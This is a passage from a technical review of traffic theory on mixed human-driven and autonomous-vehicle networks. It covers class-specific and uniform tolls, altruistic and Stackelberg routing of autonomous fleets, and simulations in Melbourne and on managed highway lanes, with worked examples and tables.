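The ratio of 24 to 18 is 4/3. Lazar and Pedarsani prove that for a degree of asymmetry k, flow-following tolls can leave total delay at k/(2√k − 1) times the optimum or more. This factor is 4/3 for k = 4 and 1.8 for k = 9, and it grows without limit as k increases. The example has µ = 1/4 on both roads, so the problem can occur even when µ is the same on every road.

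The bad equilibrium in this example is unstable, because if a few human drivers and autonomous vehicles swapped roads, the tolls would encourage more to follow. But a slightly different network, with 2.5 units of autonomous traffic and a free-flow time of 4 instead of 6 on road 1, has a stable bad equilibrium. Both classes strictly prefer to stay where they are, and total delay is 24.25 against an optimum of 20.4. *Optimal Tolling for Multitype Mixed Autonomous Traffic Networks* (Lazar and Pedarsani, 2020) gives a milder case, with a total delay of 23.6 against an optimum of 23.

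Flow-following tolls sometimes work better than fixed tolls. On the two roads with squared delay above, fixed tolls cannot guarantee the optimum, but under flow-following tolls the optimum is the only equilibrium.

Fixed tolls can also work well when the forecast is somewhat wrong. Suppose the authority charges the tolls calculated for 10 human-driven and 20 autonomous vehicles on roads A and B, but 5 human-driven and 30 autonomous vehicles turn up. Total delay is then 837.5, compared with 875 without tolls and an optimum of 835.9, so the tolls still achieve almost all of the possible saving.

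Errors can be more serious on other networks. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini, 2017) considers Braess's network with one class of vehicle and a link road that takes no time. Marginal-cost tolls calculated for 1 unit of traffic keep everyone off the link. If only half a unit travels, every trip takes 1.25, whereas without tolls everyone would use the link and each trip would take 1.

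They also show that, with one class of vehicle, the same tolls can sometimes be optimal at every level of demand. If each road's delay is a constant plus a multiple of flow to the power β, with the same β everywhere, the authority can in effect refund travellers β/(β + 1) of each road's free-flow time. The remaining cost of a route is then proportional to what one more vehicle adds to total delay, whatever the flow. On Pigou's roads, refunding half the wide road's travel time has the same effect as a toll of 1/2 on the narrow road. The method does not extend directly to two classes, because the added delay then depends on both the weighted flow and the number of vehicles.

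### One charge for everybody

Class-specific tolls have drawbacks that the theory leaves out. The authority must identify the class of each passing vehicle, which makes collection harder and raises privacy concerns. *A Necessary and Sufficient Condition for the Existence of Potential Functions* points out that surveys can reveal each type's share of the traffic, but not the type of a particular vehicle. Lazar and Pedarsani add that such tolls may be unfair, because human drivers would usually pay more even though people who use autonomous vehicles may be richer.

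Uniform charges avoid these problems, but they sometimes cannot make the optimum an equilibrium. Mehr and Horowitz give an example with µ = 1/3 on every road. One-way roads lead from town P to towns Q and R, and roads in both directions connect Q and R. Twelve units of traffic travel from P to Q and six from P to R. Human-driven and autonomous vehicles make both trips.

The road from P to R has a sixth of the capacity of the road from P to Q. At the optimum, about 1 unit of human-driven traffic bound for R goes through Q, which frees space on the road from P to R. About 1.1 units of autonomous traffic bound for Q go through R. Class-specific tolls support this exchange by charging human drivers about 12 and autonomous vehicles about 4 on the road from P to R.

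With a uniform charge, each road costs everybody the same. A human driver would go to R through Q only if P–Q and Q–R together cost no more than P–R. An autonomous vehicle would go to Q through R only if P–R and R–Q together cost no more than P–Q. Both conditions can hold only if Q–R and R–Q together cost nothing, which is impossible because both roads take time. Under the best uniform charge, nearly all traffic takes the direct roads, and the total delay is 195.6, compared with 193.5 at the optimum.

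That loss is only 1.1%, but it occurs in the best equilibrium under the best charge. Uniform charges also do little to rule out bad equilibria. Lazar and Pedarsani propose charging everybody the lower of the two marginal-cost tolls on each road, calculated at the optimum. For affine delay, they prove that total delay in every equilibrium is then at most 4k²/(3k + 1) times the optimum.

| k | Proved limit without tolls | Proved limit with the uniform toll |
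|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.43 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.29 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 5.33 | 4.92 |

The toll lowers the proved limit only when k is below about 1.45 or above about 2.8. Between those values, the limit is higher with the toll than without it. A lower limit also doesn't prove that the toll reduces actual delay, since neither limit is exact for every k.

On the mirror-image roads, with delays of kx + y and x + ky and one unit of each class, Lazar and colleagues calculate that even the best uniform toll leaves a total delay of (7k + 3)/4 − 1/(k + 1) in the worst equilibrium. For k = 3 that is 5.75, compared with 6 without a toll and 2 at the optimum.

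The toll that achieves this is 1 on either road. It makes the untolled road slower than the tolled one by 1 but leaves both classes indifferent between the roads, so equilibria still range from 2.75 to 5.75. The toll removes both the worst and the best outcomes, so it does harm if traffic would otherwise have settled near the optimum.

A uniform toll does better when autonomous vehicles take less room everywhere. In the example that opened the previous section, the delay is always 1 on road 1 and (4x + y)/3 on road 2, where x and y are the amounts of human-driven and autonomous traffic on road 2. With 0.5 units of human-driven traffic and 1 of autonomous in total, total delay is 1.5 without tolls and 0.83 at the optimum. A uniform toll of 1/2 on road 2 lowers total delay in the worst equilibrium to 1.31. Tolls on that road of 4/3 for human-driven vehicles and 1/3 for autonomous ones lower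 it to the optimal 0.83.

### A very small difference between the classes

On the mirror-image roads, a small difference between the classes' charges is enough to restore the optimum. Suppose k = 3, human drivers pay a small amount ε on road 1, autonomous vehicles pay ε on road 2, and there are no other charges. When the two roads take equally long, human drivers strictly prefer road 2 and autonomous vehicles strictly prefer road 1. Each class then uses the road where it takes up less room, the travel time on each road is 1, and total delay is 2.

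There is no other equilibrium. If road 2 were slower than road 1 by ε or more, all the autonomous vehicles would choose road 1. Road 1 would then have a travel time of at least 1, and road 2, with only human drivers on it, at most 1, so road 2 would not be slower. The same argument rules out the opposite case. Any positive ε therefore works, while 5.75 remains possible under the best uniform toll.

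If the authority mixed up the two classes, the same ε would make the worst outcome, 6, the only equilibrium. ε also has to be larger than any opposing difference in running costs. And because a traveller on the wrong road gains only ε by switching, ε must be large enough for people to notice.

Lazar and Pedarsani prove a general theorem of this kind for parallel roads with affine delay that rises with the flow of each type of vehicle. The first step is to find an optimal routing in which the two classes share at most one road. Such a routing always exists. If both classes use two of the same roads, we can exchange vehicles of one class for equal numbers of the other between those roads. The number of vehicles on each road stays constant, so total delay changes linearly with the number exchanged. At an optimum the rate of change must be zero, so we can continue the exchange without increasing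 total delay until one class has left one of the roads.

The authority then picks a target cost M and sets the tolls as follows:

- A class that should use a road pays M minus the road's optimal delay, so that everybody's route cost is M.
- A class that should leave a road to the other class pays ε more than that.
- On a road that should be empty, everybody pays a prohibitive toll.

The optimum is then the only equilibrium. The theorem also covers more than two vehicle types if the pattern of which types share which roads contains no loops.

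An earlier version by Lazar and colleagues also used prohibitive tolls to keep the classes apart. Its example has a motorway, a city street and a residential road. In the worst equilibrium without tolls, only human-driven vehicles use the motorway and only autonomous ones use the residential road, where they take more room. With the tolls, the two classes swap these roads but still share the city street, and total delay falls from 25.6 to 12.9. The later theorem implies that a small surcharge could replace the prohibitive tolls.

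No one has proved that small toll differences are enough when routes overlap. In the P–Q–R network, the tolls of 12 and 4 also have to offset the extra time that detours take, which an arbitrarily small difference could not do.

### Travellers who value time differently

If travellers value time differently, a true marginal-cost toll would charge them different amounts of money for the same road. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment (2021)* rejects this as unrealistic because prices would have to depend on each user's value of time.

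For one class of vehicle, uniform money tolls are enough to restore the optimum. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues recount that Richard Cole, Yevgeniy Dodis and Tim Roughgarden proved this in 2003 for travellers with a common origin and destination. In 2004, Lisa Fleischer, Kamal Jain and Mohammad Mahdian extended the result to any network, as did George Karakostas and Stavros Kolliopoulos independently.

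The method fixes every road's delay at its value in the optimum and treats the optimal number of vehicles on each road as a limit. It then solves a linear program that assigns travellers to routes within these limits to minimize the total money value of their travel time. The solution gives a price for each limit, equal to the amount saved if one more vehicle could use the road, and this price is the road's toll.

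Suppose the wide road in Pigou's example takes an hour, the narrow one takes half an hour at the optimum, and travellers' values of time are spread evenly between $10 and $30 an hour. A $10 toll on the narrow road is then worth paying for anyone who values time above $20 an hour. That is half of the travellers, which is the optimal number, and nobody has to reveal how much their time is worth for the toll to work.

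According to the summary in *Are System Optimal Dynamic Flows Implementable by Tolls?* (Graf, Harks and Schwarz, 2025), tolls can produce a pattern of traffic if no other routing meets the same demand with fewer vehicles on some road and no more on any other. An optimum always meets this condition when delay rises with flow, since a routing that failed it would waste time.

*Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification* (Harks, 2019) places the method in a wider theory of prices for scarce resources, in which users may consume different amounts of a resource and have different costs. The theory applies to mixed autonomy if we treat each road as two resources, one for human-driven vehicles and one for autonomous vehicles. Class-specific money tolls can then make the optimum an equilibrium even if values of time vary within each class. The authority needs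 to tell the two classes apart, but not travellers within a class. As with marginal-cost tolls when µ varies, however, this result does not rule out worse equilibria.

### Flows that vary over the day

All these results assume that traffic flows steadily. Other models follow traffic over time, and are usually based on William Vickrey's 1969 bottleneck model. In these models, each road has a fixed travel time and a maximum rate at which vehicles can leave it, and a queue forms when vehicles enter faster than that rate. The models leave out the difference in how much road space human-driven and autonomous vehicles take up, but researchers can use them to test whether the theory of tolls depends on steady traffic.

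Graf and colleagues prove that when all travelers have the same origin and destination, tolls that are the same for everyone but change with the time of day can make any time-varying optimum an equilibrium, even if travelers value their time differently.

With several origins and destinations, tolls can fail to restore the optimum even if everybody values time equally. In an example by Graf and colleagues with five groups of travellers, one group has to drive past its own destination and around a loop to keep total delay low. This creates a queue that holds back a second group, which would otherwise delay a third. If delayed, the third group would reach a bottleneck at the same time as a long stream of other traffic and leave a queue that slows the whole stream. No toll can persuade people to keep driving after they have arrived. Graf and colleagues show that making the stream longer and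 the affected roads shorter can raise the lowest total delay achievable with tolls to any multiple of the optimum.

*Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows* (2026) determines which time-varying flows tolls can produce. If all travellers have the same destination and every road takes some time to drive, tolls can produce any flow in which no traffic leaves that destination. This holds for any number of origins and even when travellers value time differently. For several destinations, the paper gives a test based on an optimisation problem similar to the linear program for steady traffic, but over continuous time.

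*Algorithms for flows over time with scheduling costs (2019)* models travellers who choose both when to leave and which route to take. It finds time-varying tolls that make an optimal flow an equilibrium, but here too the tolls cannot in general rule out worse equilibria. The authority could rule them out if it could split a road's capacity into parts and toll each part separately.

A toll that stays constant all day is easier to run, but its effects are less predictable. *Nash Flows Over Time with Tolls* (Rosner, Schröder and Vargas Koch, 2025) shows that constant tolls can produce several equilibria with different costs for travellers, even with a single origin and destination. Without tolls, those costs are the same in every equilibrium. With constant tolls, queues can also keep changing irregularly instead of settling down. This happens because a driver who takes a slow, cheap route can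 end up queueing behind drivers who left later and paid for a quicker one, so each driver's trip depends on people who leave later.

The practical loss from a constant toll may still be modest. *Simple vs. Optimal Congestion Pricing* (Jalota, Di and Elmachtoub, 2026) studies a single bottleneck and a whole city centre, each with public transport as an alternative to driving. It sets the constant toll to maximise revenue rather than minimise delay. In its calculations for realistic conditions, the cost to travellers, including the cost of arriving early or late, was at most 8% to 25% above the lowest possible. For conditions matching the current tolls on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge and in New York, it was less than 1% above. The gap widens when public transport is much less attractive than driving.

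### What the authority has to know

To calculate fixed class-specific tolls, an authority needs to know how many vehicles of each class make each trip and how each class affects the delay on every road. It must then find the optimal routing, which is difficult because total delay is not convex. An ordinary solver may stop at a routing that no small change improves, even though swapping many vehicles between routes would.

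On parallel roads with affine delay, the optimal routing is easier to find because the two classes need to share at most one road. Lazar and Pedarsani (2020) solved a two-road case by dividing it into four convex problems. Larger networks have no comparable simplification, but if delay is affine, tolls based on a suboptimal routing still guarantee that total delay is no higher than under that routing.

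*Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions (2014)* shows how to find tolls that produce a chosen traffic pattern by trying tolls and observing the resulting flows. The authority must know which pattern it wants, but not the delay functions. One version of the method, which produces specific flows for each group of travellers, also assumes that each set of tolls leads to a single equilibrium, which is often untrue in mixed autonomy.

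Tolls may also need to distinguish more than two classes of vehicle. Cars with different adaptive cruise control systems keep different gaps, and the marginal-cost toll depends on the gap. Lazar and Pedarsani give an example with three types of vehicle on three parallel roads, where separate tolls for each type reduce total delay from 80 in a bad equilibrium to 32.9. They leave open how an authority should group many types into a few toll categories, and how much delay this would add.

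## Theory: autonomous vehicles routed for the public good or for a fleet owner

An authority that cannot charge for roads might still influence how autonomous vehicles choose routes. Navigation software normally picks the quickest route, but it could instead minimise the vehicle's own travel time plus the extra delay it would cause everyone else. Researchers call vehicles routed this way altruistic. The extra delay equals a marginal-cost toll, so if human drivers keep minimising their own travel time, altruistic routing has the same effect as charging that toll only to autonomous vehicles, without any payment.

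### When altruistic vehicles reduce delay

Yi and Wei study this mixture in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents*, assuming that all vehicles take up the same amount of road. A fixed-point argument like the one for money charges shows that an equilibrium always exists. If each road's delay has the form b + kfⁿ, where f is the total flow and n is the same on every road, the total flow on each road and the total delay are unique, and only the split between the classes can vary.

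This result also follows from the refund described in the previous section. On such roads, an altruistic vehicle takes the same routes as a selfish one that gets back n/(n + 1) of each road's free-flow time. With the Bureau of Public Roads' usual power of 4, the refund leaves a fifth of the free-flow time. The refund on each road is fixed, so the two classes' costs there differ by a constant and the earlier uniqueness theorem applies. This does not hold for autonomous vehicles that take up less room.

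Altruism has no effect when all routes have the same free-flow time, because the refund is then the same on every route and altruistic vehicles rank the routes exactly as human drivers do.

Altruism cannot raise total delay if no route has more human drivers than it had when everyone was selfish. The altruistic vehicles could then recreate the old traffic pattern by making up the difference on each route. With these delay functions, their equilibrium routing minimizes total delay given the human drivers' current routes, so total delay is no higher than in the old pattern. Yi and Wei show that no route ever gains human drivers on parallel roads, or on sets of parallel roads joined end to end.

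On other networks, human drivers may move onto the roads that altruistic vehicles leave. Yi and Wei illustrate this with Braess's network plus a direct road from S to T, used by one unit of traffic. For flow f, the delays are 1 + 10f from S to A, 8 + 5f from A to T, 7 + 2f from S to B, 1 + 5f from B to T, 1 + 3f between A and B, and 11 + 7f on the direct road. Total delay falls from about 12.56 with no altruistic vehicles to 11.81 when all vehicles are altruistic. It falls in stages because, over some ranges of the altruistic share, added altruistic vehicles only replace human-driven ones on the same roads.

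In a variant, the direct road has a delay of 18.3 + f. Human drivers never use it, and without altruistic vehicles every trip takes 13.89. The first altruistic vehicles use it, although it takes 4.41 longer. If everyone else kept to their routes, each vehicle that moved there would save the others at least 4.89 in total. But human drivers change routes in response, which reduces the saving to 4.38, slightly less than the 4.41 the altruistic vehicle loses. Total delay therefore rises until about 5% of vehicles are altruistic, but only from 13.89 to 13.90, or about 0.1%.

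Yi and Wei turn this comparison into a test for networks with affine delay. If the first altruistic vehicles all choose the same previously unused route, total delay rises when their extra travel time exceeds the time other travellers save after readjusting. The test also requires some technical conditions on the routes already in use.

### Routing rules that ignore the rest of the network

A different rule may not avoid this harm. Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, consider all rules that set each road's toll using only that road's delay function and current flow. Such rules are attractive because they don't require a map, a demand forecast or an update when a road closes. But if some travellers hardly respond to tolls and others respond strongly, any such rule that lowers the price of anarchy over all networks must raise total delay on some network.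 The same limit applies to altruistic vehicles programmed with such a rule, because human drivers then correspond to travellers who ignore the tolls.

Their example takes the earlier Braess network, with two congestible roads and two that always take 1, and adds a direct road that always takes 3. The link from A to B now takes no time. Two units of traffic make the trip. Without tolls, one unit goes through A and the other through B, so every trip takes 2 and total delay is 4.

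If half of the traffic is altruistic, the selfish half takes the route through both A and B, which fills both congestible roads. An altruistic vehicle on either of these roads would add 1 to other people's delay, so the altruistic half takes the direct road. This makes the altruistic vehicles' trips longer and no one else's shorter, so total delay rises to 2 + 3 = 5.

The example relies on travellers being exactly indifferent between routes, so the old pattern is also an equilibrium. Brown and Marden's proof adjusts the numbers to avoid this. If the travel time on the two roads that took 1 is 1.125 instead, total delay rises from 4.5 to 5 and there is no better equilibrium. The theorem shows that harmful networks exist for every such rule, but not how common they are.

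Brown and Marden prove that scaled-down marginal-cost tolls never raise total delay on parallel roads, as long as the tolls are no higher than the right level for the travellers who respond most strongly. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, extend the guarantee against added delay to all networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, for travellers with the same origin and destination. On these networks, making more vehicles altruistic never raises total delay if every possible route is open to both classes.

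This condition on access matters because autonomous vehicles may be allowed on only some roads. Suppose road 1 always takes 2 units of time, road 2 takes x, where x is its flow, and road 3 always takes 1. Autonomous vehicles may not use road 3. There is one unit of autonomous traffic and one unit of human-driven traffic. If all are selfish, autonomous vehicles take road 2, human drivers take road 3 and every trip takes 1. If autonomous vehicles become altruistic, they also count the delay they add for others, so they treat road 2 as taking 2 and can settle on road 1 instead. Human drivers then fill road 2, and total delay rises from 2 to 3.

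This is the worst case for networks of this kind with affine delay. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, proves that the harm is greatest when exactly half the traffic is altruistic. Total delay can then be up to 1.5 times its all-selfish level with affine delay, and up to 3 times when delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. Selfish routing alone raises total delay to at most 4/3 and 2.15 times the minimum possible, respectively. When 10% of traffic is altruistic, total delay is at most 1.1 and 1.4 times its all-selfish level.

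Autonomous vehicles could also count only part of the delay they cause others. In an earlier paper, *The Tradeoff Between Altruism and Anarchy in Transportation Networks*, Hill and Brown look for the best weight to put on that delay when the designer does not know what share of traffic will be autonomous. They balance how far traffic could fall short of the optimum when all vehicles are autonomous against how much worse than selfish routing it could be when half are. The best weight is about 0.29 for affine delay and about 0.22 for fourth-power delay.

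| Weight on other people's delay | Affine: all autonomous, compared with optimum | Affine: half autonomous, compared with selfish routing | Degree 4: all autonomous, compared with optimum | Degree 4: half autonomous, compared with selfish routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (selfish) | 1.33 | 1 | 2.15 | 1 |
| Best compromise | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 1 (fully altruistic) | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |

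The compromise doesn't always keep total delay within 14% of the optimum. If few vehicles are autonomous, ordinary selfish routing can still make total delay up to a third higher than the optimum. The right weight also depends on local conditions. For example, *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions* (2021) finds that altruistic vehicles on the main road at motorway on-ramps reduce total delay only when their share and degree of altruism meet certain conditions.

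### A planner who commits first

So far each altruistic vehicle has chosen its route separately. Suppose a planner instead routes all the autonomous vehicles together, taking the human drivers' current routes as given. Yi and Wei prove that the equilibria are the same if delay functions are convex. For fixed human routes, total delay is then a convex function of the autonomous flows, so if no single vehicle can reduce it by switching routes, rerouting several together can't either.

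A planner does better by announcing the autonomous vehicles' routes first and allowing for how human drivers will respond, which is called Stackelberg routing. In the variant of Yi and Wei's network, if the planner controls 5% of traffic and sends it all through A but not B, that route becomes slightly slower than the others and human drivers leave it. Total delay falls to 13.81, compared with 13.90 for uncoordinated altruistic vehicles. The planner has to commit to this routing, because a vehicle routed to reduce total delay would switch to the direct road if it took the human drivers' routes as given.

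When all vehicles take up the same road space, a planner who commits to its routes first can always do at least as well as selfish routing, because it can send its vehicles along the routes they would have chosen selfishly. How much better it can do depends on the network and on its share of the traffic. On Pigou's two roads, *Modeling and Analysis of Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Anarchists and Socialist Traffic* (2019) shows that the planner can reach the optimum if at most half the traffic is selfish. The selfish drivers all take the narrow road, and the planner adds enough of its own vehicles to bring the flow there up to half the total. If the selfish share h is above half, the selfish drivers alone exceed the optimal flow on the narrow road, and total delay is 4/3 × (1 − h + h²) times the optimum. A planner with a tenth of the traffic would reduce this ratio from 1.33, its value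 with no control, to 1.21.

A strategy called SCALE works on any layout. The planner calculates the optimum and sends its vehicles along the optimal routes in the same proportions as the optimal traffic. For one type of vehicle and affine delay, if the planner controls a share α, total delay is at most

(1 + s)² / (1 + 2s) times the optimum, where s = √(1 − α).

This limit is 1.27 when the planner controls a quarter of the vehicles, 1.21 when it controls half and 1.06 when it controls nine-tenths. The planner needs to control about 63% of the vehicles to halve the worst-case waste from a third to a sixth.

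No such general guarantee holds for steeper delay functions. In *Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks*, Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer (2010) construct networks with a single origin and destination where the loss grows in proportion to the size of the network, whatever the planner does. But they also show that a planner can keep total delay no higher than the optimum for 1 + √(1 − α) times as much traffic. That is 1.71 times as much when the planner controls half the vehicles.

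In *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks*, Kolarich and Mehr extend SCALE to autonomous vehicles that take up less room than human-driven ones. On every road, their version sets the autonomous flow to the same fraction of that road's optimal traffic, even if the optimum would put the two classes on different roads. As an example, we can use the earlier roads with delays of 1 and (4x + y)/3, where x and y are the human-driven and autonomous flows on road 2, with 0.5 units of human-driven traffic and 1 unit of autonomous traffic in total.

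| Who controls what | Total delay |
|---|---|
| Everyone selfish | 1.5 |
| Planner uses SCALE for autonomous vehicles | 1.37 |
| Planner uses its best routing for autonomous vehicles | 1.31 |
| Planner also charges human drivers slightly over 2/3 on road 2 | 0.83 |

Without the charge, the planner controls two-thirds of the vehicles but cannot keep human drivers off road 2, where they take up four times as much room as autonomous vehicles. To make room for these drivers, it has to keep most of its vehicles on road 1. The charge keeps human drivers on road 1, so all the autonomous vehicles can use road 2 and total delay reaches the optimum. Swamy's *The Effectiveness of Stackelberg Strategies and Tolls for Network Congestion Games* treats fleet control and tolls as separate methods, but in this example, reaching the optimum without charging autonomous vehicles requires both.

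### A company that counts only its own vehicles

A robotaxi company has its own reason to spread vehicles over several routes, since vehicles sent down the same road delay each other. Unlike a single driver, the company considers this delay, but it ignores the delay it causes other people. When it compares roads, it takes the delay on each one and adds its own flow times the rate at which delay rises with traffic. An altruistic vehicle would use the total flow instead. *Atomic Splittable Flow Over Time Games* (2020) calls such companies atomic splittable players, meaning that each controls a noticeable amount of traffic and can divide it between routes.

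If a company controls a share α of the traffic on Pigou's two roads and everyone else is selfish, the company puts half of its vehicles on each road, whatever its share. Total delay is then 1 − α/2 + α²/4.

| Share of traffic controlled | Total delay with a public planner | Total delay with a company |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.77 |
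| 100% | 0.75 | 0.75 |

When the company controls a small share of the traffic, it achieves about half of what a planner would. It reaches the optimum only when it controls all the traffic, because otherwise some of the delay it causes falls on other vehicles.

Much of the benefit goes to people outside the fleet. In the selfish equilibrium, every trip takes 1. When the company has half the traffic, its trips take 0.875 on average, while trips by human drivers, who all use the narrow road, take 0.75.

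When several companies route vehicles, delays can depend on whether one commits first. Suppose two companies each control half the traffic on Pigou's roads. If they choose at the same time, each puts two-thirds of its vehicles on the narrow road, and total delay is 0.778. If one company commits first, it puts all its vehicles on the narrow road, and the other responds by moving some of its own to the wide road. The first company's total delay falls from 0.389 to 0.375, the other's rises to 0.4375, and the overall total rises by 4.5% to 0.8125.

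*The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game* (2007) measures how much harm a company can do by choosing its routes first when two companies share the roads. On two roads with affine delay, the largest possible loss is about 5.7%, and the paper proves an upper limit of one third for the two-company setting it studies. Moving first can therefore harm the public when a company does it, although it helps when a planner does.

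### Whether riders would accept slower routes

All of this assumes that passengers stay in vehicles that take slower routes. If a planner controls half the traffic on Pigou's roads, its passengers have a travel time of 1, while human drivers have a travel time of 1/2. The passengers are no worse off than they would be without the planner, but any one of them could halve their travel time by driving instead. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* raises the same concern about optimal routing, which can give some users much longer trips than others.

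The planner could pay passengers in autonomous vehicles to compensate them. Each would need a payment worth 1/2 in time, and they make up half the traffic, so the total would be 1/4, which equals the whole saving in travel time. Human drivers receive all of that saving, so a charge of 1/2 on each of them would cover the payments, but altruistic routing would then require money.

Passengers may also accept a small delay for a small discount. *Altruistic Autonomy* (Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues, 2018) assumes that each passenger accepts any route that takes no more than a certain multiple of the quickest route's time. In its example, three routes out of Beverly Hills in Los Angeles take 25, 30 and 35 minutes without congestion. If everyone is selfish, people use the 30-minute route only once congestion has slowed the 25-minute route to 30 minutes. If some passengers accept a 20% longer trip in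 exchange for a cheaper ride, a planner can send them on the 30-minute route and keep the 25-minute route flowing.

A small tolerance for slower trips can prevent long delays in this model because a jammed road carries fewer vehicles. Suppose human drivers exactly fill the quickest road and autonomous vehicles exactly fill a slightly slower one. If all travellers were selfish, they would jam the quickest road until both roads took equally long. Some traffic would then spill onto a third road, and the first two would jam further until they were as slow as the third. The longer the third road, the more time would be lost, without limit. Passengers in the autonomous vehicles would prevent this loss by accepting the slightly slower road.

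Bıyık and colleagues also simulated circular single-lane roads. The table gives total delay in vehicle-seconds per second.

| Routing | Two roads | Four roads |
|---|---|---|
| A jammed equilibrium | 297 | 599 |
| Best equilibrium with everyone selfish | 136 | 200 |
| Autonomous vehicles accept trips up to 25% longer | not simulated | 172 |
| Up to 50% longer | not simulated | 167 |
| Up to 150% longer | 69 | not simulated |

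On four roads, most of the improvement comes from avoiding the jammed equilibrium, which does not require anyone to accept a slower trip. If passengers accept trips up to 25% longer than the quickest, that saves a further 14%, and doubling this tolerance adds little. On two roads, the large gain from altruism depends on passengers accepting trips up to two and a half times as long as the quickest. Bıyık and colleagues leave open how a planner would move traffic out of the jammed state.

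These calculations also hold the number of autonomous vehicles fixed, so dissatisfied passengers cannot leave the fleet. *Incentivizing Efficient Equilibria in Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* lets demand for autonomous travel vary, so the planner must weigh lower delay against serving fewer people.

A limit on detours can even prevent an increase in total delay. In the variant of Yi and Wei's network, the direct road that raises total delay takes about a third longer than the human drivers' routes, so passengers with a 20% limit would refuse it. They would accept the planner's better route through A, which takes only 1.6% longer.

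## Computed and simulated networks: what happens on city maps

The networks in the theory are small enough to solve by hand, and many were designed to show how bad an outcome can get. To estimate the effects on ordinary street maps, some researchers compute an equilibrium for a whole network, including tolls, reserved lanes or a fleet. Others simulate individual vehicles and let the autonomous ones learn their routes by trial and error over thousands of simulated days.

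### Tolls and central routing in Melbourne

*Joint routing and pricing control in congested mixed autonomy networks* (Mansourianfar, Gu and colleagues, 2020) combines tolls with altruistic routing on a 140-square-kilometre part of Melbourne. A central agency chooses routes for all the autonomous vehicles, taking into account the delay they cause others. Human drivers choose their own quickest routes and pay a toll for each kilometre they drive in the city centre. Autonomous vehicles are exempt from the toll, which gives their owners a reason to accept central routing. Demand is fixed and covers 6 to 10 a.m.

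The simulation assumes that human drivers react in 1.5 seconds and autonomous vehicles in 1 second. It also allows 7 metres for each vehicle's length and the gap it leaves at a standstill. At 60 kilometres an hour, a human-driven vehicle takes up 32 metres of road and an autonomous one about 24, so µ is about 0.74.

The program sets tolls to keep traffic in the centre near 15 vehicles per kilometre of lane, the density beyond which flow starts to fall. After each simulated morning, it raises the toll for any 15-minute period when traffic was too dense and runs the morning again. The table gives average times inside the tolled zone in minutes, and converts tolls to minutes at $15 an hour, as the study does.

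| Autonomous share | Human drivers' time, no toll | Human drivers' time, with toll | Toll | Human drivers' route cost, with toll | Autonomous vehicles' time, no toll | Autonomous vehicles' time, with toll |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.35 | 6.11 | 0.96 | 7.07 | – | – |
| 20% | 8.10 | 5.70 | 1.56 | 7.26 | 8.55 | 6.45 |
| 40% | 6.83 | 5.67 | 2.52 | 8.19 | 7.52 | 7.41 |
| 60% | 6.54 | 5.57 | 5.88 | 11.45 | 6.71 | 7.48 |
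| 80% | 6.40 | 5.43 | 8.16 | 13.59 | 7.10 | 7.52 |

When few vehicles are autonomous, the time human drivers save in the zone is worth more than the toll. They break even when about 30% of vehicles are autonomous. At 60%, a human driver saves one minute and pays a toll worth nearly six minutes, because autonomous vehicles, which are exempt, fill the centre and the program charges the remaining drivers more to make room. Autonomous vehicles slow down at shares of 60% and 80% in the figures of Mansourianfar and colleagues, although they write that pricing shortens trips through the zone for both classes. If every vehicle is autonomous, nobody pays and the centre is as dense as it was without a toll. The charge on human drivers in the two-road example had the same weakness.

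These averages leave out drivers who go around the centre to avoid the toll, and the study does not report travel time by class for the whole network. Across the network, central routing of 40% of vehicles cut average travel time by 25%, and the toll improved on that only slightly. Part of the 25% comes from higher capacity rather than routing, because every vehicle that joins the central scheme also reacts faster than the human-driven one it replaces. A run with selfish autonomous vehicles would have separated the two effects, but the study did not include one.

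Central routing saved less in a test on the Nguyen network, which has 19 roads. Total travel time fell 7%, from 183 hours when no vehicles were centrally routed to 170 hours when all of them were. Most of the saving came from routing the first 20% of vehicles and the last 40%.

The follow-up paper *Joint Routing and Pricing Control in Bimodal Mixed Autonomy Networks* (Mansourianfar, Gu and Saberi, 2024) charges autonomous vehicles a discounted toll instead of exempting them. It also drops the assumption of fixed demand and lets travellers choose among three modes of transport, including buses that pay no toll.

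### Reserved lanes and tolled lanes

An authority could instead separate the classes by lane. Ng and Mahmassani (2024), in *Highway Managed Lane Usage and Tolling for Mixed Traffic Flows*, simulated a three-lane highway with special rules for one lane. The highway carries 6,000 vehicles in a morning peak, of which 40% are autonomous and 20% are carpools with two or three people. If the special lane has a toll, the toll rises in 20-cent steps as the lane approaches the density at which traffic breaks down. The table shows average travel times in minutes for six of the eight policies they compared.

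| Rule for the special lane | All vehicles | Autonomous | Human drivers travelling alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to everyone | 10.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Toll for human drivers travelling alone | 9.1 | 7.5 | 11.0 |
| Toll for all vehicles except carpools | 10.8 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Toll for everyone | 11.8 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Only autonomous vehicles and carpools | 20.2 | 12.9 | 28.2 |
| Only autonomous vehicles | 27.6 | 16.3 | 35.2 |

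Charging only human drivers who travel alone gave the shortest average time, 13% below that of an ordinary lane. Autonomous vehicles gather in the lane, which is free for them, and can follow one another closely there. The toll keeps out enough other traffic to prevent a breakdown. About 11% of the lone drivers paid the toll, at an average of $1.42. As a group, lone drivers lost half a minute compared with a lane open to all.

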